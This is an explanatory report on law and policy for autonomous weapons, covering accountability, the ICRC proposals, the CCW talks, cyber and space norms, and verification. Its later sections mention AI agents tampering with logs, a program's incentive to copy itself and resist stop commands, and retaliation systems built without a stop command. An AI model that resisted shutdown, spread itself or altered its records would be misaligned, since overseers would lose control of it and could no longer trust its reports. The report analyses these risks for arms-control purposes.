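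There is also a good argument that breaking up a satellite in a high orbit is indiscriminate, since the attacker cannot limit the effects of the debris, but no court has ruled on this.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. In his view, the programmers could not foresee the decision, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is pointless. Criminal law partly supports this argument. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act, but this rule depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.

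Commanders are responsible for their own decisions, including the decision to use an autonomous weapon. If unpredictable weapons are indiscriminate by nature, as the ICRC argues, a commander breaks the law by launching one, whatever it does next. A commander who knows that a type of drone has mistaken tractors for tanks and sends it over farmland anyway could not claim that the next mistake was unforeseeable.

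There may still be nobody to convict for the first unforeseen mistake. The same is often true of mistakes made by humans. In October 2015 an American aircraft with a human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. Autonomy would probably widen this existing gap in criminal responsibility, because it divides the decision among more people, as happened with Patriot in Iraq.

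A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. Victims still need to show a breach, and a reasonable mistake may not count as a breach. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, without accepting legal liability.

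The law on peacetime accidents in orbit has a similar gap. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state pays for damage its spacecraft does on the ground, regardless of fault. For damage to another spacecraft in orbit, it pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. If an autonomous satellite dodges debris and hits another country's satellite, that country would have to find a mistake in how people designed or operated the autonomous one to claim compensation.

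An opponent can also cause the mistake. In the CCDCOE's *Scenario 22*, one state plants malware in the other's air-defence missiles, causing some to fly off course into towns. The missiles were a lawful target, but *Scenario 22* treats the attack as indiscriminate because the attacker could foresee where they might land. Responsibility therefore falls on the state that planted the malware, not the one that fired the missiles. The same reasoning would apply to a state that hijacked an enemy's drones over a city, but the victims would first have to prove the hijacking.

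## What new limits are proposed, and could anyone check that they are kept?

Under existing law, commanders answer mainly for what they could reasonably have foreseen, which is hard to prove when a machine selected the target. Supporters of new rules want to settle some questions beforehand by banning certain autonomous weapons and limiting how armies may use the rest.

### The Red Cross proposal

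Since 2021 the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit how they use them.

| Proposed measure | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Users cannot direct the attack or limit its effects |
| Ban on targeting people | Sensors cannot reliably recognise civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering |
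| Only targets that are military by nature | An object loses its military use before the strike |
| Limit on duration | The situation changes after launch |
| Limit on area | The weapon reaches places its users know little about |
| Limit on scale | One error repeats across many strikes |
| Human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off | Nobody corrects an error that the designers did not foresee |

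A simple calculation shows why one limit is not enough. Suppose that ten civilian vehicles an hour pass through each square kilometre of a search area, and that a drone's target check mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. Over 20 square kilometres and five hours, the expected number of mistakes is:

10 × 20 × 5 × 0.001 = 1

Halving both the area and the time reduces this to 0.25. But if an opponent finds a way to make the check fail every time, the smaller search still allows 250 mistakes, whereas a cap of two strikes would allow only two.

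The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends two measures that were missing from a July 2026 draft of the rules: the ban on targeting people and the restriction to targets that are military by nature. It warns that police forces could adopt weapons built to target people, and that armed groups could modify them. To support the second measure, it gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A missile or a warship is much less likely to change in this way.

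The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. It would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside, because the ICRC's main concern is mistaken identity, and a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a soldier who is still fighting.

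### The decision in Geneva

Governments discuss these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, but have not banned another type of weapon since.

At the review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing them. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days and worked out "elements" that a future instrument might contain.

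The group adopted these elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Days later, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the adopted text lacks provisions on traceability, predictability and reliability. The ICRC had called such requirements essential in August.

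On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, urged states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* gives the vote as 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

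A vote to negotiate rules is a weaker commitment than support for a ban, which HeadTopics' headline attributes to 163 states. In August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text.

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. A Swiss ambassador chaired it, and the Swiss foreign ministry announced "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Anews reports that the experts have two years to develop the instrument and will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

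Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying a report by The Guardian, adds that the experts must develop the instrument by consensus. A single state could therefore block the text in the expert group, and again when the treaty's members decide whether to adopt it.

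### What each side argues

The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* summarises the arguments in its working paper:

- Existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and nobody has established that they are indiscriminate.
- States can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly.
- A treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratify it.
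- Autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

The last argument has some force, since a more accurate weapon may need fewer shots, but it gives no reason why a ban on unpredictable weapons would hold back accurate ones. The argument about speed is also hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months, according to РБК-Україна.

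Russia also considers existing law sufficient and sees "no convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It supports human control but wants each state to decide what form this takes. On the first day in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

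China's position is less clear. It says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are right. In Excélsior, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri calls this calculated ambiguity. In 2021 China supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them. Under such a rule, every army could keep a stockpile of them ready, and its opponents would have to trust it not to use them.

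European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations before the conference, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The seven countries wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Britain supported further work under the CCW but did not commit to a treaty.

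Press reports conflict on whether France and Germany support binding rules. IBTimes UK lists both among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for such rules, whereas РБК-Україна lists both among the opponents. Germany's position is between the two, according to its foreign ministry's statement to the news site heise, which HeadTopics reposts. Germany is ready to negotiate a binding protocol but would accept a weaker mandate if everyone else could. With France, it promotes banning weapons that are entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. Few commanders would want a weapon entirely outside human control, so the proposal's effect would depend almost entirely on the regulation.

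Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia could not block it, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

### Whether the elements cover software and spacecraft

The experts' definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) determines which systems any later rules would apply to. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Despite the word "lethal", the definition includes systems that only damage objects. The draft does not mention software, networks or orbit, and neither did the chair when he summarised the final version in September.

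The table shows how the December definition might apply to systems like those that fight on networks and in orbit.

| System | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Drone swarm that selects its own targets | Yes |
| Orbiting interceptor that fires without approval | Probably, since nothing in the text excludes space |
| Satellite that automatically jams others | Unclear, because a jammer may not count as a weapon |
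| Worm that destroys machinery, like Stuxnet | Unclear, because lawyers disagree about whether code can be a weapon |
| AI agent that only steals data | Probably not |

Even if a worm counted as a weapon, most of the cyber operations of 2025 and 2026 would fall outside the CCW, which applies only in armed conflict. The draft's limits also fit software badly. Under the draft, states should restrict the duration, area and number of engagements, but it does not cover copying, and a limit on each copy of a worm does not limit the total across all copies.

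The ICRC's proposed restriction would be very strict if it applied to software, because armies and civilians buy the same models of computer and hardly any are military by nature. It would also rule out autonomous attacks on commercial satellites, which become military objectives only through their use.

Before the group adopted the text, the chair clarified that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. The Altius drone is semi-autonomous in American use because an operator approves each strike, but it would count as autonomous under this definition if it can attack without that approval.

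He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A swarm that may attack any tank it finds would therefore meet the definition. His explanation does not settle how a swarm should recognise the tanks of a formation that has scattered.

### The Pentagon's own limits

US Directive 3000.09 shows that a major military power can accept some limits of this kind. The 2023 version requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for input. The Pentagon must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.

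The directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so a commander who intends a three-day search of a whole province can comply with it. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but some defensive weapons are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, like the 2012 one, excludes cyberspace capabilities. The law of war would still apply to an American worm, but the directive's limits on time and area would not, even though software can stray much further than a drone. The directive is also only Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without the agreement of Congress or other countries.

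### Proposed rules for cyber operations

Governments have agreed to some voluntary limits on their cyber activity. In 2015 a UN expert group drew up eleven norms, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies.

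The norm covers only intentional damage, so the makers of a worm like NotPetya could claim they never meant to hit hospitals abroad. It also covers only operations that already break international law, so it adds little to existing duties. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that a permanent forum has since replaced a UN working group on cybersecurity, and that many delegations would rather improve how existing norms are applied than add new ones.

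Writing in *Nature* in 2018, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, two philosophers then at Oxford, worried that AI systems that respond to attacks automatically could escalate a conflict. They wanted states to define legitimate targets and proportionate responses, test their systems in exercises with allies, and have an international authority monitor the rules. The exercises are the easiest to arrange, since allies can hold them without an enemy's consent. But they would not reveal how a system reacts to enemy software, whose makers keep it secret.

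Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that the debate has concentrated too much on physical weapons. A drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare it to an industrial accident. A military AI agent that copies itself could keep going, and they expect states to build such agents to threaten power, water and fuel supplies. They propose three kinds of measures:

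- **Preventing proliferation.** Governments should not leak attack tools or give capable agents to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before they publish such systems.
- **Better defence.** Operators should look for unusual behaviour rather than known malware, track abnormal copying across networks, and use decoys to trap and study an agent.
- **Resilience.** Utilities should divide their networks into separate segments and keep manual controls, paper records and other backups that work without computers.

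Their prediction is less certain than their remedies. They acknowledge that there is no public evidence that a fully autonomous military agent is in use, and that an agent spread over many distant computers would be slow. The 2026 experiments support parts of the prediction, but none has demonstrated a worm that runs a capable model entirely on ordinary captured devices.

Resilience benefits a country even if every other country cheats. It also helps against criminals, accidents and ordinary worms. If Maersk had planned an offline backup, for example, it would not have depended on the one copy of its directory that survived NotPetya by luck. Dubber and Lazar admit that this is old advice, which many operators have ignored because of the cost.

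### The pledge against destructive tests in orbit

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. More than 30 states have since made the same commitment, including all members of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have destroyed satellites in such tests, have not made the commitment.

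The pledge is narrow. It does not prohibit destroying a satellite in war, weapons already in orbit, or tests that produce no debris, and it does not mention autonomy. But it addresses the longest-lasting harm to outsiders, and anyone with a good radar can detect a violation. For example, Russia could not have hidden the 1,500 fragments from its 2021 test.

Wider proposals have made less progress. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 177 to 2 to call for preventing an arms race in space, with Israel and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. An earlier resolution asks for measures with effective verification, which could include a ban on placing weapons in space, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

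Such a ban would be hard to enforce because many spacecraft have both peaceful and hostile uses. A rule about behaviour would be easier to check. For example, states could agree not to come within a set distance of another country's satellite without notice. Trackers can measure that distance whether a person or a program is steering the spacecraft.

### Machines that fear their own destruction

A more unusual proposal would change the machines' motives. In The Strategy Bridge's *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare*, Sorin Matei, a communication researcher, argues that the danger is too much obedience rather than rebellion. Two equal armies of precise machines, each ordered to win at any cost, would destroy each other. He therefore wants armies to give their machines a fear of annihilation and a version of the Golden Rule that covers their treatment of both machines and people. Several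 independent routines, each with slightly different information, would make every decision together.

Matei bases part of his argument on a model of combat by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it. If both sides are equally effective and fight to the end, the larger side, with A machines against B, keeps:

√(A² − B²) machines

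A force of 1,000 would therefore beat a force of 800 and have 600 left, while two forces of 1,000 would wipe each other out. This supports Matei's claim about equal armies, but not his proposed law that more precise machines bring heavier losses. If greater precision made both sides twice as effective, the battle would end in half the time with the same losses. The better argument is that a faster battle gives leaders less time to stop it.

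The fear could also make matters worse, because a machine that wants to survive has a reason to shoot first, and a program that wants to survive has a reason to copy itself and resist a stop command. Fear of retaliation would not protect civilians, who cannot threaten the machine. The Golden Rule might protect them, but only if the machine could recognise them and apply the rule to them. Attack drones such as the Shahed could not follow the rule because they destroy themselves when they strike.

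An army that adopted the rule on its own would face machines without that fear, and it could not check its opponent's software. Matei expects the full technical solution to take decades. The remedy is less useful than his observation that great powers may reject fully automated war because it would ruin the winner too.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Even an inspector standing next to a drone cannot tell whether it will wait for a person's approval before its next attack. A ban on the ability to attack without approval would be easier to check than a rule about when that ability may be used, but a software update could restore it overnight.

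Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armies would keep sealed records to prove that a person had controlled each engagement. In outline, the system would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record. Even a tiny change to the record would produce a different hash.
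3. The army sends the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret.
4. If someone later questions the strike, the army hands over the record. Inspectors calculate its hash again and compare the two.

Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the record since the army sealed it, but they don't prove that the record was accurate or that the operator understood what was on the screen. For example, a Patriot crew that trusted a false track would still have produced a genuine record of a human decision.

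Inspectors could also check records at random. If 1% of the records showed a strike without an operator's order, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such record (1 − 0.99^300). This would help to uncover carelessness, but a government that cheated deliberately could forge a record before sealing it, or not seal one at all. Still, if a town reported a strike and the army had no sealed record of it, the army would have to explain why the record was missing.

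The method works least well where autonomy matters most, such as when jamming cuts the link to a drone. The control station can then record the operator's last order but not what the drone did afterwards, and the impact usually destroys the drone's own recorder. For AI agents, the record may be unreliable. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face incident, so a recorder would have to be out of the agent's reach.

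Software poses a further problem because a state can keep hidden copies. Dismantling a missile in front of inspectors leaves a state with one missile fewer, but a state that deletes a worm in front of them may still have a copy. Even physical stockpiles are hard to verify completely. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared chemical weapons factories, yet in September 2024 the head of their organisation still did not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

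A state that showed its attack tools to inspectors could also make them useless because, as Dubber and Lazar point out, others can repair the flaw a tool uses once they know about it. Governments resist much milder forms of openness, too. On 4 September Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Even if states did share their code, inspectors would need to confirm that the weapons in the field ran the same code.

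Inspectors may therefore learn more from a weapon's effects than from its design. A worm that turns up in 60 countries has exceeded any reasonable limit on spread, whatever its makers claim about their safeguards. Proving who released it takes longer. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack.

### Whether restraint loses to speed

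Armies have good reason to fear that limits will make them lose battles. Fast drones can leave no time for human approval, and jamming can cut the link needed to give it. States also abandon restraint when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, the simplest autonomous weapons that target people.

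Not all of the proposed limits slow a weapon down, so a side that accepts limits will not always lose to one that does not. Speed matters most against incoming missiles and drones, which are military by nature, and the ICRC's proposal would let machines attack them without a person approving each shot. A rule that required such approval would put the defender at a far greater disadvantage, and a government under attack would probably break it. Limits on area and duration do not delay a shot, although they may force an army to launch more weapons to cover the same ground.

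Defenders of computer networks can also act quickly without letting their agents spread, because they can install one on each of their own machines in advance. Attackers gain more from agents that spread, because spreading may be the only way to reach a target behind several other networks.

States also have selfish reasons to avoid weapons they cannot confine, and these reasons, unlike a treaty, do not depend on inspectors. NotPetya hit Russia's state oil company, and debris from Russia's missile test endangered Russian astronauts.

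But self-interest protects outsiders only when the attacker expects to share the harm. NotPetya's makers accepted the risk to others, and a government whose economy depends little on the internet may have even less to lose. Dubber and Lazar describe a more worrying case, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically after an enemy destroyed a state's leadership or cut it off from its networks. They think it would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. The threat would deter only if the enemy believed nobody could stop the attack, so the state that built it would have a reason to leave out the stop command.
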